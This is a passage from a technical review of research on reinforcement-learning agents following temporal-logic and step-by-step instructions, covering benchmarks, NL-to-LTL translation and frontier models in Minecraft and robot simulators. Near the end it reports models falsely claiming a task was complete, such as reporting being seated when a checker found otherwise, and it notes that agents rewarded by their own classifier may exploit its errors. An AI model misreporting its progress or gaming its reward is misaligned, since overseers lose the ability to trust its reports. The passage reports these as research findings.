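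| Blue or magenta, then yellow, with no green on the way | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Yellow, but after entering green or blue, magenta must come first | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

LTL2Action does worst on order and best on the condition, but the tasks also differ in length, requiring visits to three, two, two and one zones. A robot can easily avoid triggering the condition by driving straight to yellow without touching green or blue. Most of the successful robots probably did this, since they took only 116–136 steps on that task, compared with 215–496 on the others. The high scores are therefore weak evidence that agents handle "if" well.

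These scores also don't prove that wording was the main obstacle in CrafText, where no agent exceeded 17% on order tasks, because ZoneEnv is easier in other ways too. It requires no skill except driving, and unlike CrafText's agents, its agents receive a record of their progress and a signal whenever they break a rule.

GenZ-LTL can also give up on an impossible alternative. In one test, the robot had to reach either a place that was both blue and green or a magenta zone, without touching yellow first. The blue and green zones never overlapped, but they were closer than the magenta one, so the value function usually scored them higher. The other agents tended to get stuck there. GenZ-LTL switched to magenta after a time limit, having avoided yellow throughout the failed attempt.

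### Agents that look one subgoal ahead

Guo and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes more from the many combinations of basic facts that can hold in a state than from the structure of the formula or its automaton. In their tests, GenZ-LTL did well even on sequences of up to 12 subgoals, but nothing the robot did in those tests could make a later subgoal impossible.

Vaezipoor and colleagues had already shown why that matters. In their example, one room contains a blue square and a red square, and another contains a blue square and a green square. The doors lock behind the agent. Whether the instruction is to go to blue and then red or to blue and then green, an agent that considers only "blue" picks the right room half of the time. Abate and colleagues found the same 50% limit in a version with one-way conveyor belts.

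Two papers titled *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* develop an alternative. Giuri, Jackermeier and Abate (2025) presented the idea at a workshop. Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026) evidently reworked it. The later paper includes all three earlier authors and keeps the central idea and worked example, but it uses a new network and new test worlds. Both methods give the agent a sequence of short logical conditions to reach and avoid, taken from the automaton. The 2026 method, StructLTL, focuses on the current condition but also takes later ones into account.

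Jackermeier and colleagues tested it in a modified ZoneEnv in which all green zones disappear once the robot enters a purple one. The robot therefore has to visit green before purple in any task that requires both, even if the formula allows either order.

GenZ-LTL's scores there are almost exactly what choosing subgoals at random would produce. Suppose the robot is equally likely to pick each open subgoal, which is reasonable if it goes to the nearest zone and the zones are placed at random. In "yellow, then green, and purple at any time", it must pass over purple twice, first for yellow and then for green, which happens with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.25$.

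| Task | Blind choice | GenZ-LTL | DeepLTL | StructLTL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purple and green, in either order | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Purple or red, then green | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Yellow, then green (no red before yellow), and purple at any time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Red, yellow, then green (no red between yellow and green), and purple at any time | 0.125 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.81 |

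So GenZ-LTL can evidently drive to the zones and obey the formula's rules, but it doesn't account for the consequences of entering purple. On five tasks in the same world that don't force this choice, it scored 0.92–1.00 and StructLTL scored 0.93–0.99, so looking ahead makes little difference unless one subgoal can interfere with another.

That situation is common in games like Minecraft, where making one thing uses up materials that another needs. Even when an instruction is clear about which orders are allowed, the agent may still have to work out which of them are possible.

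### Facts that are true together

Guo and colleagues have a point about combinations, and the structured methods address the same problem. In the chess world of Giuri and colleagues, the agent is a white king that has to reach squares attacked by certain black pieces and avoid squares attacked by others. The board has five black pieces, but a square can be under attack from several at once, which gives 12 different combinations. An agent that treats each combination as a separate fact faces

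$$12 \times 2^{11} = 24{,}576$$

ways to pair one combination to reach with a set of others to avoid. If no two pieces ever attacked the same square, there would be only $5 \times 2^{4} = 80$.

A logical condition is much shorter than a list of the combinations of facts that satisfy it. Suppose there are four facts, $a$ to $d$, and the agent may move on if $a$ holds alone, with $b$, with $d$, or with both. These four combinations reduce to "$a$ and not $c$". An agent that has learned to achieve $a$ and to avoid $c$ may then be able to meet this new condition without practising it separately.

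In the chess world, this helped on two sets of tasks, where Giuri and colleagues' method succeeded in 82.6% and 74.3% of episodes, compared with 68.8% and 67.1% for DeepLTL. On the other five sets that an agent can finish, the two methods' success rates were within three percentage points of each other. Every method succeeded less often as the number of pieces to avoid rose from one to five.

Jackermeier and colleagues found larger gaps in a warehouse where a robot carries crates and vases between regions. When agents had trained only on conditions with up to two facts, they faced new ones with three:

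| Task | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL, unmerged sensors | StructLTL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Be in region A with a crate and a vase | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| The same, then put both down there | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.96 |

GenZ-LTL couldn't merge its sensors here, because merging requires the same type of sensor for every fact, and the robot perceives regions and objects differently. Without that simplification, its results also varied widely between training runs. Its advantage in ZoneEnv thus depends partly on every basic fact there being a coloured zone.

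### Describing the remaining task to the network

Representation matters even when two agents track the same formula. SemLTL, the method of Abate and colleagues, combines progression with an automaton. It labels each stage with the formula that remains to be satisfied and builds a stage only when the agent reaches it.

The network receives numbers that describe what each event would do to the formula, rather than the formula itself. One of these numbers is the change in trueness. Trueness is the share of true-or-false settings that make the formula true when each part whose main operator is temporal is treated as a single variable. The formula $(\lnot b\,\mathsf{U}\,a) \land \mathsf{F}b$ has two such parts, and both must be true, so its trueness is 0.25. After the sword, only $\mathsf{F}b$ remains, with a trueness of 0.5. After the stones, the formula is false and its trueness is 0. The sword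 therefore gets $+0.25$ and the stones $-0.25$.

These numbers describe only the next event, so a second set describes which events will matter after it. For the sword, the second set gives the stones the highest value, 1.0. In the conveyor test, SemLTL reached only 50% without the second set and found the best solution with it.

These success rates are from LetterWorld. "Stages" is the average size of the full automaton, and "built" is how many stages SemLTL constructed per episode.

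| Tasks | Stages | Built | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | SemLTL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short tasks from earlier research | 9 | 4.1 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| A choice of three 3-step sequences, with something to avoid at each step | 233 | 5.4 | 0.57 | none | 0.99 |
| A choice of six 4-step sequences, with one thing to avoid throughout | 1,072 | 6.8 | 0.12 | none | 0.91 |
| One goal and eight "if" rules | 300 | 2.8 | 0.74 | none | 1.00 |

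DeepLTL has no score on the larger tasks because it must first list every path through the automaton, and it hadn't chosen an action after ten minutes. LTL2Action and SemLTL rewrite the formula in the same way on these tasks and differ mainly in how they turn it into numbers, yet LTL2Action scores 0.12 on the six alternatives and SemLTL scores 0.91. This is good evidence that the representation of structure matters when the network receives the whole task. GenZ-LTL uses an exact program to handle the structure, so its success doesn't show that the structure would be easy for a network.

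The "if" rules again seem easier than they look. SemLTL built only 2.8 stages on average, and two of those are probably the start and the end, so its agents must have triggered few of the eight rules.

### Detecting the events

All of these methods assume a detector for each basic fact. A simulator supplies error-free detectors, but real ones make mistakes. If a detector wrongly reports a forbidden event at one step in 1,000, over 400 steps it marks about a third of obedient episodes as failures, since $1 - 0.999^{400} \approx 0.33$. If a detector misses the sword, the agent stays in the first stage and may keep making swords until time runs out.

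*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the built-in detectors with learned ones. It illustrates the problem with a boss who asks an employee for the "dax" and then wants the "blick" thrown away. The employee knows which task comes first but not what a dax or a blick is.

Their method has three steps:

1. People supply a small set of recorded episodes, with labels for which basic facts hold at each moment. A classifier learns to predict the labels from what the agent observes.
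2. A reward machine, which is a task automaton that also pays rewards, describes the task in terms of these facts. For example, the agent might have to reach a red triangle, a green object, and a blue object that isn't a triangle, in that order.
3. The agent practises the task and rewards itself according to the classifier and the reward machine, without any outside signal of success.

Random movement may never make any of the basic facts true, particularly with a robot arm. Li and colleagues therefore also use the same recordings to learn how close the agent is to making each fact true, and combine these estimates into guidance for the whole task.

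The method was tested in a grid world seen as images and on a simulated robot. It learned behaviours that never appeared in the recordings and did better than methods that learned to recognise whole tasks at once, as judged by the true facts rather than by the agent's own classifier. The approach still requires labels for every basic fact. An agent rewarded by its own classifier may also learn to seek out situations where the classifier is wrong, so testing against the true facts is essential.

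### Translating the sentence

If a person gives the instruction in English, a program has to translate it into a formula, and the program can misunderstand the English just as an agent can. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), GPT-4o, a model from 2024, produced a formula with the correct meaning for 8.3% of sentences, and for 14.7% after seeing five examples. The paper's own system reached 27.8%. The models' main error was writing valid formulas about events that weren't on the list they had received. An agent couldn't use a formula about `make_sword`, for example, if its detector only recognised `craft_sword`. Current models are much stronger, so these rates are probably out of date.

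*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) found that translation succeeded less often as the formula and its automaton grew and as the formula's temporal operators became more deeply nested. Sentence length had a less consistent effect. Part of the measured error came from the wording of the English paraphrases in the test. After human checkers rewrote 29.3% of them, average success rose by 9.3 points in one setting and 10.7 in the other.

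*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) comes closest to comparing results by type of construction. Recent models usually did well on requirements of the form "if this happens, do that" or "keep doing this until that", often reaching a correct formula within a few attempts. The exception was one requirement whose "if" the models often reversed. Such an error is easy to overlook. For example, the rule to open the window whenever the temperature is high is $\mathsf{G}(\lnot h \lor \mathsf{F}o)$. Reversing it gives $\mathsf{G}(\lnot o \lor \mathsf{F}h)$, which a robot can satisfy in any weather by never opening the window.

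*LTLGuard* (2026) also improved small models' translations by allowing only valid formulas as output and showing the models similar examples. It still couldn't translate one sentence in an older test set, but that sentence isn't comprehensible English.

A reasonable translation can also be marked wrong. An instruction with "after" has a strict and a weak reading, and a test with a single reference formula accepts only one of them. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) supplies example traces along with its sentences and formulas. If the person who gave the instruction is shown a trace that satisfies only one reading, they can say which one they meant before the agent starts.

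## Giving the agent a step-by-step plan

A language model can turn an instruction into a list of short steps, which the agent receives one at a time. The agent no longer has to interpret words like "after" or remember how far it has got. In the 2026 follow-up to CrafText, this raised the success rate on single goals from at most 19% to 43%. Even agents given plans written by people failed at more than a third of those goals.

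### What the planner takes over

Volovikova and colleagues call their system SuperIgor. One of their prompts for the language model contains the example "Make a pickaxe from wood", with this plan:

1. gather wood
2. gather wood
3. make a table
4. gather wood
5. gather wood
6. make a wooden pickaxe

Given "collect a stone after crafting a sword", a planner that interprets "after" correctly puts the sword first. The agent receives "craft a sword" and later "collect a stone", so it doesn't matter that the sentence named the stone first, and the agent never has to tell "a before b" from "b before a". The agent's place in the list records its progress, like the state of a task automaton.

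According to the planner's prompt, the agent will carry out each step without knowing what it did before, so every step has to make sense alone. The example doesn't fully meet this requirement, because steps 1 and 2 are identical. An agent that holds one piece of wood and reads "gather wood" can't tell whether this is step 1, which it has finished, or step 2, which it still has to do. "Have two pieces of wood" would avoid the problem, since the inventory shows whether the step is complete.

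In CrafText, Volovikova and colleagues gave the PPO-T+ agent its whole plan at once. The agent still had to work out which step it was on, and it scored only 0.17 on order tasks.

### What a list of steps can't hold

Given the instruction "craft only a sword or only a pickaxe", the planner has to choose one, say the sword, before anyone knows which tool is easier to make in this world. It then gives the agent the instruction "craft a sword" without saying that a pickaxe is now forbidden.

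A step-by-step plan fails in a different way for "Do not drink until you have made a table". The obvious plan is to gather wood, make a table and drink. An agent could complete these steps in order and still break the instruction by drinking from a lake on its way to the trees. The plan lists only what to reach, whereas the reach-avoid pairs from an automaton also include what to avoid. The planner could write "gather wood without drinking", but the agent would then have to understand "without".

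A fixed list of steps also can't handle a task in which one step depends on what the agent observes along the way. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) includes a task in which the agent measures the temperature of a substance, then puts it in a yellow box if the temperature is above 0 °C and in a purple box if it is below. The list can't specify the right box because the temperature isn't known when the list is written.

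Planning again during the episode solves this last problem. *HiPER* (2026) prompts the agent to reconsider its current subgoal at every step using the latest observation, so it can choose the box after reading the thermometer. But whatever does the replanning needs access to the whole instruction and a record of what has happened so far.

Plain lists can also be too strict, because they fix an order even when the instruction leaves it open. *StructRL* (2026) has a language model write stages that the robot must complete in order, each with subtasks that it can complete in any order. That format suits "visit the box and the purple door, then the grey door", but it cannot represent a prohibition or a branch.

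### How SuperIgor writes its plans

SuperIgor's planner is Qwen2.5-14B, a language model with 14 billion parameters. It reads the training instructions and lists the goals in each one, reusing earlier names so that "kiln" and "furnace" don't become two subtasks. SuperIgor then asks it many times whether one subtask requires another. It keeps a prerequisite only if the lower end of a confidence interval for the share of "yes" answers is high enough. At 95% confidence, a 90% share gives a lower end of 0.60 with ten answers and 0.83 with 100.

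The result is a graph of prerequisites. For each instruction, SuperIgor takes the goals, adds everything they require, and sorts them all so that prerequisites come first. It produces up to 20 alternative plans per instruction.

This procedure handles order words poorly because it treats the goals as an unordered set. One of Volovikova and colleagues' instructions is "craft a furnace and then collect wood". Making a furnace requires wood, so the sort puts wood first and drops the wood that should be collected afterwards. If neither goal requires the other, as with eating and making a sword, the sort may put either one first. As published, the method extracts the goals an instruction names, but not their order or number.

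### Training the agent on one new skill at a time

The agent learns with PPO and receives the game image together with a DistilBERT vector of the current step. It also has an extra action, DONE, which replaces the current step with the next one. Nothing checks whether the agent has finished the step. The reward comes only after the whole instruction, so the agent has to learn from the outcome of entire episodes what "make a table" means and when that step is complete.

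SuperIgor makes this feasible with a skill curriculum. The agent first trains on plans that contain a single skill. A skill counts as mastered once the agent succeeds in at least 70% of the episodes that include it, and the agent then trains on every plan with at most one unmastered skill.

Suppose the agent completes an unfamiliar step 5% of the time. A plan of three unfamiliar steps then succeeds about once in 8,000 attempts. If the agent has learned to complete two of them 70% of the time, the plan succeeds with probability $0.7 \times 0.7 \times 0.05 \approx 0.025$, or about once in 40 attempts.

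With human-written plans, the agent mastered 14 subtasks in 10 billion steps with the curriculum and 5 without it. With SuperIgor's own initial plans and the curriculum, it mastered 12.

After training the agent, SuperIgor runs it on the candidate plans in 50 different worlds and pairs plans that worked well with plans that worked badly. It uses these pairs to tune the planner by direct preference optimization. For an instruction $q$ with a better plan $x^+$ and a worse plan $x^-$, the loss is

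$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log \pi(x^+ \mid q) - \log \pi(x^- \mid q))\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the planner's probability for a plan, $\sigma$ squashes a number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference. Lowering the loss makes the better plan more likely relative to the worse one. The agent then trains again on the plans that the planner now ranks highest. This feedback can correct a misread sentence only if the checker would catch the mistake.

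The table shows success rates on single goals after Volovikova and colleagues removed one part of the system. They did not run a second cycle for the last two versions.

| Version | First cycle | Second cycle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete system | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| No preference tuning | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Planner not first trained to reproduce the initial plans | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| No curriculum | 0.08 | none |
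| No prerequisite graph | 0.06 | none |

The curriculum and the graph matter most, and each is nearly useless without the other. The choice of planner also matters. Phi-4, Mistral-7B and gpt-oss-20b produced so many synonyms for the same subtasks that the agent would have had more goals to learn than with the original instructions.

### FOCUS and its strict scoring

Volovikova and colleagues tested SuperIgor on FOCUS, a new set of more than 900 instructions built from CrafText's Achievements tasks. Some instructions have a single goal and others combine several.

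An episode succeeds only if the agent completes every requested goal, triggers no other achievement and then chooses DONE. (Achievements needed for a goal are presumably exempt, since making a furnace requires collecting stone.) The rule stops an agent from passing by following the same routine of gathering, crafting and eating whatever the instruction. Every instruction in FOCUS therefore implicitly includes the word "only". But because the rule never changes, an agent can learn it as a habit, so a good score would not show that the agent understands "only".

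FOCUS also provides little evidence about how agents handle "then". In "craft a furnace and then collect wood", the agent must collect wood before it can make the furnace, so a checker that looks only at achievements would mark the instruction complete once the furnace is made, even if the agent collects no wood afterwards.

### Results with generated and human-written plans

| Agent | Single goals | Combined goals | Combined goals, reworded | New combinations |
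| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agents without SuperIgor's plans | 0.10–0.19 | 0.08 | not stated | not stated |
| SuperIgor, first cycle | 0.34 | 0.06–0.07 | 0.09 | not stated |
| SuperIgor, second cycle | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.12–0.17 |
| Human-written plans | 0.56–0.65 | 0.43 | not stated | 0.22 |

The first row covers PPO-T, PPO-T+ and FiLM. In a separate cost comparison on single goals, PPO-T had a cost of 0.03 and FiLM 0.06. The higher range may include a lenient variant that Volovikova and colleagues also ran, in which the episode ends automatically once the agent meets the goal.

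Rewording the instructions barely lowers SuperIgor's score, as one would expect if the planner turns "devour cow meat" and "consume beef" into the same step. Volovikova and colleagues also conclude that generated plans generalize to new combinations better than human-written ones. On new combinations, SuperIgor keeps 57–81% of its score, against 51% for the agent with human-written plans, but that agent still scores higher.

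The scores with human-written plans are the most informative because they show how often the agent fails when the planner makes no mistakes. With these plans, the agent fails 35–44% of single goals and 57% of combined ones. If a combined instruction has two goals, two independent attempts would both succeed 31–42% of the time, so the agent's 43% success rate suggests that most of the failures come from the individual skills. After 10 billion steps, the most advanced skill it had mastered was collecting iron.

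It is harder to explain why the agent's score halves on new combinations, since every step in them is familiar and the agent sees only one step at a time. The agent may be starting familiar steps from unfamiliar situations, as the robots did when they joined known skills into new sequences. The new combinations may also be harder goals in themselves.

Language models that played the game directly did worse than SuperIgor. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.24 on single goals and 0.05 on combined ones, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.14 and 0.04. Newer models are much stronger, so these results are weak evidence of what language models can do now.

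### Do frontier models fail on the sentence or on its execution?

In *ViTL*, Liang, Dai and Vasile (2026) tested planning alone by simulating the walking and having GPT-5.2 choose only the next object to visit. GPT-5.2 completed 88.3% of 2,000 commands that combined order, alternatives and "do not … until". The rate was 95.3% when GPT-5.2 instead translated each command once into linear temporal logic (LTL) and an automaton chose the objects to visit.

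In one of two published failures, GPT-5.2 chose the television first, although the command forbade this until the agent had reached a bed. In the other, it declared the task finished after five objects, when one more visit to the toilet would have satisfied the command. Both commands are more complicated than most people's requests, with three alternatives and three prohibitions each.

Execution was a bigger problem. Liang and colleagues' robot found a single object in about 54% of simulated episodes, so it would find three in a row only about 16% of the time, even with a perfect planner.

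*LiveCraft* (Xie, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in Minecraft itself, keeping the goals the same but changing how the model saw and acted. The table gives Claude Opus 5.5's scores on eight survival stages, measured as the average percentage of checkpoints passed.

| What the model works with | World while it thinks | Score | Stages completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Screenshots, keyboard and mouse | keeps running | 30.3 | 0 |
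| Screenshots, keyboard and mouse | paused | 38.4 | 0 |
| Text descriptions and simple commands | keeps running | 51.2 | 2 |
| Text descriptions and simple commands | paused | 81.0 | 5 |
| Automated routines for travel, crafting and combat | keeps running | 98.9 | 7 |

The goals are the same in every row, so misreading them can't explain the low scores at the top of the table. The last row is weaker evidence of good planning, because the routines already contain much of the knowledge needed to survive in Minecraft. Each score also comes from one run per stage.

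GPT-6 Astra ended all 16 of its stage runs with screenshots while most of the time remained. In its final messages it reported that the objective was incomplete. It had given up, whereas GPT-5.2 had wrongly judged that it was finished.

Robot tasks can be hard both to plan and to carry out. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* that GPT-6 Astra completed 80.3% of planning tasks, where it could use ready-made operations, and 41.8% of manipulation tasks, where it had to control a robot's movements or skills. Opus 5.5 scored about 48% on both. The two sets of tasks differ, so the gap between GPT-6 Astra's scores is only a rough measure of how much having to control the robot lowers its success rate.

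Some of the planning failures occur when the model turns the instruction into actions. DeepSeek's model cleaned a bar of soap and put it in the simulator's "Bathtub" when the goal required "BathtubBasin". Gemini 3.8 made the same mistake but corrected it by moving the soap. In another task, Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek's model issued the command to sit on a couch, reported that they were seated and stopped, but the checker found that they weren't. Even frontier models, then, sometimes choose the equivalent of the DONE action before the task is complete.

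An agent can also abandon a good plan. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models write plans for household tasks in a text game and then act one step at a time. The agents followed their declared steps in order in only 22–27% of runs, and almost never when the plan had eight or more steps. Programs that enforced the structure of the plan raised the success rate from 0.48 to 0.92. The best of these programs tries several plans and keeps the most promising result, so part of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

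How a model controls the robot can matter as much as the plan. Anthropic reports that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervise a pretrained controller.
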